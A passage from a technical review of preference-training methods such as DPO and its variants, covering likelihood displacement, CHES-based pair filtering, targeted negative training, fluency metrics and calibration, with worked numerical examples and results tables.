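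It is less clear how much of this effect remains when training also rewards a true continuation. If both continuations are single tokens after the same prefix, their gradients on all other logits cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that when training on such a pair changes only the output layer, the preferred token cannot lose probability. They conclude that squeezing does not fully explain displacement. Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and displacement as the same thing, but a method that weakens squeezing may leave other causes of displacement in place.

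*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* accepts that the pushes cancel at the first token but argues that they do so less and less after it. Once one text has "Paris" and the other "London", a penalty on a later word no longer has a matching reward after the same prefix. The thesis tests this with a toy model that has 16 tokens and predicts each one from the token before it. The preferred and rejected sequences were random and equally long, so there was no real preference to learn. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, while training on both concentrated them on a few tokens. This supports the idea that squeezing accumulates over a long text, but the experiment did not measure whether the preferred sequence became less likely.

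Online training can squeeze probability too. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured how often at least one of 128 attempts solved a competition problem. This rate did not rise steadily with more training, which they attribute to squeezing. They then alternated GRPO with training that raises the probability of the model's own less likely solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the rate on one set of problems from 53.3% to 63.3%. The less likely solutions can be wrong, so the method is poorly suited to factual questions that the model gets only one attempt to answer.

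### How a preferred answer loses probability

Razin and colleagues studied displacement in its simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

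| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
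| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected answers were opposites, the removed probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space before it. When they meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it answer "Yes". The results were similar with IPO and without the initial fine-tuning.

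The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a hidden state h, and each token z has an output vector W(z). The logit of z is the dot product of the two. A gap loss on this pair moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never), which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

W(z) · [W(No) − W(Never)].

In an invented example, "No" has the vector (−1, 1), "Never" has (−2, 1) and "Yes" has (1, 1), where the first number measures agreement. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (1, 0), which points towards agreement. A step of size one in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three answers started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, but all the probability they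 lost has gone to "Yes".

Training also changes the output vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" up. That probability falls only when the change in the hidden state pushes it down by more.

The same idea gives a test for continuations of any length. Let ∇⁺ and ∇⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small step on a gap loss moves the weights along ∇⁺ − ∇⁻, so the log-probability of the true continuation changes in proportion to

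‖∇⁺‖² − ∇⁺ · ∇⁻.

The true continuation loses probability when the dot product of the gradients, ∇⁺ · ∇⁻, is greater than ‖∇⁺‖². Lowering the false continuation's probability then lowers the true one's by more than training directly on the true continuation raises it.

### The CHES score

Computing two full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues instead derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, which needs only one pass of the model over the data. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the true continuation, and S⁻ the same sum for the false one. Then

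CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient test with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The exact theory weights each product of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat answers, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every model. The preferred answers lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the lowest-scoring one. Neither the number of edits separating two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted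 the effect.

The plain score depends on length because a longer rejected answer adds more dot products between hidden states, and more than 99% of these were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. For filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version that replaces each sum with an average over tokens.

In a safety training experiment, they sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt and trained models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most training pairs compared two refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. A tradeoff between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the training aimed only at refusal.

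### Factual pairs that differ by one word

The two halves of a pair such as "in Paris in 1955" and "in London in 1955" probably have very similar hidden states, so their gradients may overlap strongly. Training on the close edits recommended earlier for isolating a fact could therefore also lower the probability of the true sentence. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues tested one-token opinions, general chat and refusals, but not factual sentences that differ by one word.

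Razin and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Pal and colleagues (2024) in which pairs with small edits led to displacement. DPO also did badly on the nearly identical code completions of Erfanian and colleagues, who did not report the probabilities that would confirm displacement as the cause. In ordinary preference data, however, the number of edits did not predict displacement, so similar wording alone is not a reliable warning sign.

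CHES may be little help with such pairs. If each continuation is a single token after the same prefix, both sums consist of the same hidden state, so the score is exactly zero whether the pair is "Paris" and "London" or "Paris" and "Thursday". The length-normalised score for a one-word edit in a longer sentence should also be close to zero, which is near the top of its range when the two averages have similar norms. A filter that removes high-scoring pairs from a mixed dataset would then discard the one-word factual edits first. A short trial run that plots the probabilities of the true and false continuations separately is a more direct test.

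Pairs can also interfere with one another. In the balanced design described earlier, "Paris" is true for Ma and false for Rostropovich. Razin and colleagues show that when one pair rejects a token that another prefers, training on the first pair usually also lowers that token's probability after the second pair's prompt. The balanced design is still useful, but it does less to keep the true answers probable.

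Displacement is likely to harm factual answers more than chat. Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct. The same should hold for short factual answers, such as a birthplace.

### Giving the true continuation more weight

The simplest remedy is to add the ordinary likelihood loss on the true continuation. This loss keeps raising the probability of that continuation even after the gap loss has become small.

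Two other methods change the inside of the DPO formula. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the changes in the true and false log-probabilities since the reference model. DPO uses their difference, r⁺ − r⁻. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, uses

r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺).

The last term is zero until the true continuation becomes less likely than it was at the start, and then penalises the fall. DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses

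r⁺ − f · r⁻,

where f lies between 0 and 1 and weakens the push on the false continuation.

Suppose that, for one pair, ‖∇⁺‖² is 1, ‖∇⁻‖² is 2 and the overlap is 1.2. The table shows the change in each log-probability for a small step, in the same arbitrary units.

| Loss | True | False | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 50% extra weight on the true continuation | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

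The last row applies to an added likelihood term of that relative strength, or to DPO-Positive with λ = 0.5 once its extra term is active. All these changes turn the fall into a rise, but they also make the gap grow more slowly and leave the false continuation more probable than DPO would.

Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift's one-step gain over DPO in the true continuation's log-probability is proportional to (1 − f) times the overlap. With a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. For the rest it was negative, so weakening the penalty leaves the true continuation with a lower log-probability after one step than DPO would. They recommend keeping f close to 1, which reduces the gap only slightly, and report that DPO-Shift scores better than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

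Some pairs in UltraFeedback contain almost no preference. In one, both answers were "Female." The two gradients are identical, so they cancel under DPO and the model learns nothing from the pair. DPO-Shift still raises the answer's probability, because it subtracts only part of the rejected answer's gradient.

There is little evidence about which of these methods works best for facts. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reported that its own method, MixDPO, did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with an added likelihood term on Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, but that comparison was about general alignment rather than accuracy. The code autocomplete study is closer to this problem. In that study, ORPO, whose loss includes a likelihood term, did far better than DPO on the same near-identical pairs.

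*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the training objective measures distance from the reference model. Its loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in experiments. The paper proves that its condition on the distance measure is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

### Filtering the pairs

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals both by adding a likelihood term and by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, but filtering raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more than that.

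Filtering by CHES score tended to remove pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies and keep those with one of each. Some of the advantage may therefore come from giving the model clearer examples of what to refuse. A judge's labels could pick out these mixed pairs without CHES. The equivalent for facts would be to drop pairs of two true answers or two false ones, though removing pairs of two hallucinated answers gave mixed results in the F-DPO study.

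Discarding 85% or more of a dataset also loses any facts that appear only in the true halves of the discarded pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise keeps pairs whose answers are too similar for a gap loss, but uses them only as comparisons that guide the search for better weights.

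### Sharpness-aware training

Luo and colleagues change how each training step updates the weights, without changing the loss or the data. They use a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, which first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Doing this for a whole network nearly doubles the computation. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the final layer's weights and added 2% to 3% to training time for Pythia-2.8B.

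The theory uses the same fixed-feature model as the analysis of squeezing. A penalty enlarges the model's prediction error, and does so fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. In a direction with curvature c, one step multiplies the error by about 1 + s · c, where s depends on the step size. The sharpness correction changes this to

1 + s · (c − k · c²),

where k grows with ρ. The subtraction is largest where c is large, so it slows the fastest growth most. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of preferred answers and stopped the most confident response from gaining.

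They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, this time keeping half the pairs when they filtered by CHES.

| Training | Refusals on training prompts | Refusals on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Filtered pairs and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Filtering again did better than changing the training alone, and the combination did best. But displacement was mild here, since plain DPO lowered the score on the training prompts by 3.5 points, compared with nearly 26 for the same model in the original experiment. The test figures are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests 65 test prompts. If so, logits-SAM succeeded on three more prompts than plain DPO, and the combination succeeded on six more than filtering alone.

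The method is sensitive to ρ. On a dialogue dataset, DPO's answers beat the starting model's 70.5% of the time. With ρ at 0.0001, the method raised this rate to 72.3%, but the rate fell to 69.5% with ρ at 0.00001 and 68.5% with ρ at 0.001.

### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the preferred answer's probability does no harm if the gains go to equally good answers. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that DPO-like methods improve generation despite displacement. It finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens, so a large fall in an answer's total log-probability may come from a few such tokens. Logging the change for each token would show whether the factual word lost probability or only the words around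 it did.

For factual training, the useful measure is the total probability of true answers, however the model phrases them. Suppose the probability of "He was born in Paris" falls from 0.10 to 0.02, while that of other sentences that place Ma's birth in Paris rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The total probability of a true answer has then risen from 0.40 to 0.52. If sentences about London had gained the probability instead, the true total would have fallen, but the three curves for the original pair could look the same. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by sampling answers before and after training and checking where each one places Ma's birth.

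## Keeping the text fluent

When training lowers the probability of a false continuation, that probability can also go to text that is not a sentence. Zhang and colleagues show this with a summary from the news experiment described earlier. The original model wrote that Aer Lingus had cancelled all flights between the UK and the Republic of Ireland, and the automated heuristic flagged the place names. After negative likelihood training, the summary began "Aer Lingus is to stop flying to" and then repeated "the" until it ended. A plausible explanation is that the penalty removed the name that would have followed "the" without supplying another.

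Unlikelihood training tends to produce a different fault, a pair of question marks in the middle of a sentence. In a second experiment, on replies to online comments, the original model wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", and the retrained one wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a ?? inbot." Both experiments used T5, whose tokenizer prints its "unknown" token as a double question mark with spaces around it, so the symbols may be that token. The third kind of failure, the total collapse mentioned earlier, happens when training includes no likelihood term on acceptable text.

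### What perplexity misses

Trainers often check fluency with perplexity. They either use the trained model to score ordinary human text or use an outside model to score what the trained model writes.

The first check averages over many tokens, so it can hide rare faults. If one token in 1,000 becomes 1,000 times less likely and the rest stay the same, a perplexity of 12 rises only to about 12.1. The prefixes are also always human-written, so the check doesn't test whether the model can recover from its own errors, such as writing "the the". The small rise in perplexity that Li and colleagues found on ordinary conversation therefore doesn't show that their model still wrote fluent replies.

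This check can even rank the model that writes worse text first. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with several losses. With the likelihood loss, the model had a perplexity of 18.0, but when it always chose its most likely token, 51% of the four-word sequences it wrote were repeats. With their contrastive loss, the model had a slightly worse perplexity of 18.7, but its repetition rate was 0.8%.

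The second check fails because loops are easy to predict. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used prompts, fine-tuning or changes to internal activations to make models of up to 14 billion parameters write about a chosen topic. One language model rated the fluency of the text, and another measured its perplexity. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between fluency ratings and perplexity was zero. Text that repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity, while fluent but unusual prose could have high perplexity. None of the methods used a contrastive loss, but perplexity would have the same problem with any method that causes loops.

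A model that produces both repetitive and incoherent text can also have a near-normal average perplexity, because the two faults shift it in opposite directions. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), deliberately repetitive answers had a mean perplexity of 1.25 and incoherent ones 13.24, with normal answers in between. A loose perplexity threshold also misses some faulty text. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) discarded text whose perplexity was more than ten times normal, but a setting that produced phrases such as "singularly singular singular" reached only 1.15 times normal.

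Simple counts detect loops better. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) correlated at 0.81 with rated fluency. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the texts being compared should be the same length. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity together with the share of repeated four-word sequences and the entropy of the word distribution, which is low when a text keeps using the same few words. None of these measures reliably detects a stray "??", which has to be counted separately.

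### A fixed target for the removed probability

Targeted Negative Training, the method of Zhang and colleagues, specifies where the removed probability should go. At a position with a flagged token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token set to zero and the rest rescaled to add up to one:

p_new(v) = p_o(v) / (1 − p_o(flagged)) for every other token v.

Here p_o is the original model's probability. At positions with no flagged token, the target is the original distribution unchanged.

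Among all distributions that give the flagged token zero, this one is closest to the original. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log[q(v)/p(v)],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For any q that gives the flagged token zero,

KL(q ‖ p_o) = KL(q ‖ p_new) − log(1 − p_o(flagged)).

The last term does not depend on q, so the total is smallest when q equals p_new.

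In the earlier four-token example, with "Vienna" flagged, the method divides the other three probabilities by 0.70. The table compares this target with the distribution each loss produces after five steps of size one, applied directly to the logits.

| Next token | Before | Target | Targeted training | Unlikelihood | Negative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (false) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
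| Vienna (false, flagged) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Paris (true) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

The targeted column uses KL(p_new ‖ p), where p is the model under training. A step on this loss changes each logit by the target probability minus the current one. The first step is identical to an unlikelihood step, because unlikelihood also moves the model towards a rescaled distribution. But unlikelihood rescales the current model's probabilities, so any gain by "London" carries over into the next step. The target p_new is fixed, so if "London" ever exceeded 0.71, the loss would push it back down.

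"London" is also false, but the target makes it more likely and keeps it 3.3 times as probable as "Paris", as in the original model. The method preserves every unflagged error, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can make unflagged errors similar to the flagged ones more common. If reviewers flag "London" as well, the target becomes 0.75 for "Paris" and 0.25 for everything else. They can flag the two cities in either order, or months apart, and get the same target, which makes it practical to correct a model in stages.

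Rescaling can harm fluency when the original model gave the error nearly all the probability. If "Vienna" had a probability of 0.99, the method would multiply the probability of every other token by 100, including tokens that make no sense there. The method should work best where the model already had a reasonable alternative.

### Which divergence, and at what cost

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the trainer has to choose a direction. The forward version, KL(p_new ‖ p), weights each token by its target probability. The flagged token's target is zero, so any probability it still has raises the loss only by leaving less for the other tokens. The reverse version, KL(p ‖ p_new), weights each token by its current probability. With a target of zero, this version would be infinite as long as the flagged token had any probability left, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.000001 to every target probability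 before rescaling.

In the example, if the other tokens are already in the right proportions, the forward loss is 0.36 and the reverse loss about 3.5 when "Vienna" has probability 0.30. When that probability is 0.01, the losses are 0.01 and about 0.08. The reverse version therefore penalizes the last traces of an error more. This agrees with the experiments, in which using the forward version throughout changed the text least but could remove errors only up to a point. Variants that used the reverse version at flagged tokens could remove more.

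Two variants that need less computation use a divergence only at flagged tokens and the ordinary likelihood loss everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues describe the likelihood loss as a one-sample estimate of the forward divergence, which requires the training text to be a random sample from the original model. They instead generated the text by always taking the most likely token. The likelihood loss therefore pushes the probability of an acceptable token from, say, 0.6 towards 1, while the full divergence would keep it at 0.6.

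Computing the full divergence doesn't require extra sampling, since one pass through a model gives the probability of every token at each position. But the trainer has to keep the original model in memory and run it on every batch. DPO also uses a reference model, but a trainer can compute and store a single reference log-probability for each text in advance. The targeted method needs the whole distribution at every position, which would take far more storage. After training, the original model is no longer needed, and generating text takes the same amount of compute as before.

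Another drawback is that a person or an automated system has to flag the tokens. In early trials, including the positions after a flagged token helped keep the new model close to the original, although in theory they should not matter because the new model should never reach them.

### Disfluencies in the 2024 experiments

The news experiment used 11,301 test articles. Invented content here means a name or other specific item that the heuristic could not find in the article. The table compares the methods at settings that removed at least 75% of such cases. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in the old and new summaries overlap, and identical text scores 100.

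| Training | Invented content | BLEU | Word repeats | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted, reverse divergence and likelihood | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

Negative likelihood produced roughly one repeated word for every nine summaries. These counts understate overall repetition because they leave out repeated phrases.

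The targeted variant caused far fewer faults than the other two, and its rise from 76 to 99 repeats is small enough to be due to chance. However, its BLEU score was slightly below unlikelihood's, so it did not stay closer to the original text. It was one of the two variants that needed less compute, and the only targeted one listed at this level. The variants that compute the full divergence everywhere stayed much closer to the original, but at smaller reductions.

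They did better on the comment replies, where the unwanted behaviour was toxic language, which appeared in 8.2% of the original model's replies. When that rate was cut by at least 75%, the three full-divergence variants left between 35% and 40% of replies word-for-word the same, compared with 20% for unlikelihood and 2% for negative likelihood. Each variant produced three stray question marks, compared with 1,122 for unlikelihood. Insults may be easier to remove cleanly than invented facts because a sentence often still works without one rude word, while a summary that loses a name needs another in its place.

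Zhang and colleagues repeated the news experiment on a larger model, a version of PaLM 2 with one billion parameters. The targeted methods again offered the better trade-off between removing errors and preserving the text, but only up to a 50% cut in invented content, and larger cuts were hard to achieve with them. The older losses made larger cuts possible and, past 50%, kept the output closer to the original text, but they introduced many more obvious disfluencies.

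On the comment task, every method changed the model more when it trained on labelled human comments than when it trained on the model's own replies. Zhang and colleagues summarised the trade-off between similarity and toxicity as the area under a curve, where higher is better. Switching from the model's own replies to human comments lowered the area from 73.9 to 41.9 for the targeted methods and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the other two.

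Fine-tuning without the penalty, only on examples free of invented content, is simpler, but it did not preserve the text either. On T5-base it lowered the rate of invented content from 21.3% to 13.6% but left fewer than 7% of the summaries unchanged. On PaLM 2 it lowered the rate only from 25.4% to 22.9%.

### Contrastive token training

The contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues offers another way to leave irrelevant tokens alone. At each position, with a(true) as the logit of the correct token, the loss is

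log(1 + Σ exp(a(neg) − a(true))), summed over the unwanted tokens.

This is the softmax gap loss from earlier, applied at single positions. It raises the logit of the correct token, lowers the logits of the unwanted ones and leaves the others unchanged. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, most of the probability that "Vienna" loses goes to "Paris". Targeted Negative Training spreads it over all the remaining tokens, so "London" gains the most. The contrastive loss is better in this case, but it requires knowing the right answer.

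Jiang and colleagues add the ordinary likelihood loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight, which lowers the probability of irrelevant tokens. They designed the method to stop repetition, so their unwanted tokens were the previous 60 tokens, excluding the correct one. A token that appeared several times was counted each time.

| Training of GPT-2 small | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated words |
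|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 18.0 | 50.9% | 71.0% |
| Unlikelihood, on tokens | 18.9 | 33.9% | 60.9% |
| Unlikelihood, on tokens and then whole texts | 18.9 | 14.4% | 52.0% |
| Contrastive token loss | 18.7 | 0.8% | 22.1% |
| Human text | – | 1.1% | 29.9% |

The whole-text version of unlikelihood penalises repeated phrases in text that the model generates during training. It needed a learning rate of 0.000001, because at ten times that rate the model often wrote the same token over and over. The contrastive loss avoided this problem even at 0.0001.

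However, the model may have overcorrected. It repeated fewer words than people do, and ordinary writing has to reuse words such as "the". On texts of only 50 tokens, its perplexity rose from 26.0 to 64.0. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to training and test texts differing in length, but perplexity stayed below 28 for the two unlikelihood versions.

After the researchers removed highly repetitive examples, crowdworkers compared text from the contrastive model with text from the whole-text unlikelihood model. They preferred the contrastive model in 48% of cases and the unlikelihood model in 43%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The main benefit of the contrastive model was therefore removing loops rather than improving the writing in general.

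The contrastive model's text was less repetitive but could still be false. Given a prompt about a man who married around 752, the model wrote a varied account in which Henry VIII, who became king in 1509, granted permission for some construction in 758. The unlikelihood model's continuation kept repeating "the parish of St John's". Jiang and colleagues did not test a factual version of the loss, which would use false answers as the unwanted tokens.

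A trainer can also treat repetition as a second kind of unwanted text. *FOCUS & RePAIR*, for example, combines its margin loss against loops with the ordinary likelihood loss. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a DPO-style loss against repetitive text generated by fixed rules, and reports improvements after 300 steps. It uses rule-generated text rather than the model's own output because some of that output may be good, and penalising good text can damage the model.

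### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published counts of word repeats or stray symbols in models much larger than these after contrastive training against false statements. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections mostly report accuracy or helpfulness. A collapse would show up in those scores, but a fault in one answer out of a hundred might not.

The nearest evidence comes from research on unlearning. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that applies negative likelihood to selected spans of text. The paper uses GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and measures fluency as log perplexity (the average loss per token) on 1,000 web pages.

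| Facts to erase that GPT-J knew | Share it could still state | Log perplexity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,951 | 74% | 2.31 | 2.34 |
| 5,702 | 54% | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| 40,182 | 0.04% | 2.31 | 121.94 |

Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens would give a log perplexity of 10.8. A log perplexity of 121.94 means the model gave almost no probability to the tokens that came next, so perplexity on ordinary text does detect damage this large. In the first two rows, the model could still state more than half the facts. Those rows appear to show little damage, but they don't show that the loss can erase facts thoroughly without harm.

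Detecting subtler changes requires reading the model's responses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model reads pairs of responses from before and after training and describes how they differ. A second model then uses the description to predict whether other responses came from before or after training, and the method keeps the description only if these predictions are reliably better than chance.

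They applied this to a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned, without a contrastive loss, to forget Harry Potter. No description of a difference between the models passed the test on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about named people and groups. The fine-tuned model more often left blanks or placeholders, gave vague answers and made false statements. The effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.644. It appeared mainly on the kind of prompts that factual training also uses, so a fluency test should include prompts about people, places and organisations.

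### Choosing the penalty weight

No theory gives the right weight for the penalty, so in practice researchers train at several weights and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues tried every power of ten from 0.0001 to 10,000, using the learning rate that had worked best at a weight of one. For each level of remaining errors, they kept the run with the highest BLEU score. The resulting curve shows how much the text changes as more errors are removed. They chose the runs using validation data and reported the results on separate test data.

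An invented example shows how to read such a curve:

| Penalty weight | Errors removed | Error-free texts left unchanged | Word repeats per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 95% | 7 |
| 1 | 55% | 88% | 7 |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 12 |
| 100 | 85% | 20% | 110 |

Going from 10 to 100 removes only five more percentage points of the errors and ruins the text. The useful choice is between 1 and 10, and depends on how bad a false statement is compared with an awkward one. A run at 3 would be a sensible next step. The third column counts only texts that originally had no errors, because texts with errors are supposed to change.

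The weights do not transfer well from one task to another. At the 75% cut, the best weight for negative likelihood was 1 on news summaries and 0.01 on comment replies, while for unlikelihood it was 10 on news summaries and 1 on comment replies. Lowering the weight also cannot fix every problem, since neither loss reached a BLEU score above 54 on news summaries at any weight. At a weight of 0.0001 the penalty is almost absent, so much of the change must have come from the likelihood term. In that case it makes more sense to replace the likelihood term with the full divergence from the original model, or to train for fewer steps.

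The test set must be large enough to show rare faults. The original T5 model produced about seven word repeats per 1,000 summaries, so in a test of that size, a rise to nine or ten could easily be chance. Evaluations should also report average length alongside the curve, since a model can remove errors by writing shorter answers.

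## What happens to calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and how often they are correct. If a well-calibrated model assigns 100 answers a confidence of 0.7, about 70 of them are correct. After training, a model can write fewer false statements and still be overconfident in the ones that remain. This matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

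### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers that have similar confidence. It takes the difference in each group, ignores the sign and averages the results, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

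Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Some researchers form groups with equal numbers of answers and others use equal ranges of confidence, so ECE values from different studies are not directly comparable.

The Brier score averages (p − z)² over all the answers without grouping them. Here p is the confidence in an answer, and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower scores are better, and the score for all ten answers is 0.225.

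A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are correct, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong ones. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.24, and its AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones would be 0.5 instead of 0.71. Calibration results are therefore much easier to interpret when they include both ECE and AUC.

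### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

A model's confidence that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris can mean three different quantities, and training can move them separately.

**Token probability** is the probability the model assigns to "Paris" after the prefix. When only certain answers are allowed, as in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all the allowed answers. This does not work for a free-form sentence, whose probability shrinks with length. The evaluator can instead ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Contrastive factual evidence, which compares a claim's probability under two instructions, also uses token probabilities.

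**Agreement** is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, even if they phrase it differently. For example, if 14 out of 20 samples answer "Paris", agreement on that answer is 70%. If training concentrates probability on one answer, which the squeezing effect can cause, nearly all the samples will agree whether that answer is right or wrong.

**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "Confidence: 9 out of 10". Training pairs about birthplaces contain no such text, so they can change stated confidence only indirectly. The probability of "Paris" could rise from 0.70 to nearly 1 while the model still wrote "9 out of 10".

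The studies below measure token probabilities, stated confidence or the confidence of an outside checker. None of them measures agreement after training with a gap loss.

### Why a gap loss can produce overconfidence

Suppose a model must choose between two birthplaces for each of many little-known cellists. Its only clue is the surname, and the city that fits the surname is correct in 70% of the pairs. The model cannot tell those pairs from the other 30%, so it learns the same gap in favour of the fitting city for every pair.

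Let h be the growth in that gap since training began. The average DPO loss is

0.7 · [−log σ(βh)] + 0.3 · [−log σ(−βh)].

Its slope is zero when σ(βh) = 0.7, which means

h = ln(0.7/0.3) / β = 0.847/β.

At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when h = 8.47, which multiplies the odds of the fitting city by about 4,800. A model that started at even odds ends up giving that city a probability of 0.9998, although it is right only 70% of the time.

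In the formula, σ(βh) is calibrated, because it equals 0.70, the share of pairs in which the fitting city is the true one. But the model's own probability depends on h, which is ten times as large as βh. The logistic loss without the factor β or a reference model has no such mismatch, and the model's probability settles at 0.70. The table gives the minimum for several losses, starting from even odds. The last column is the fitting city's share of the two cities' total probability.

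| Loss | Gap at the minimum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no reference model | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 8.47 | 0.9998 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DPO, β = 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Hinge, margin 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |

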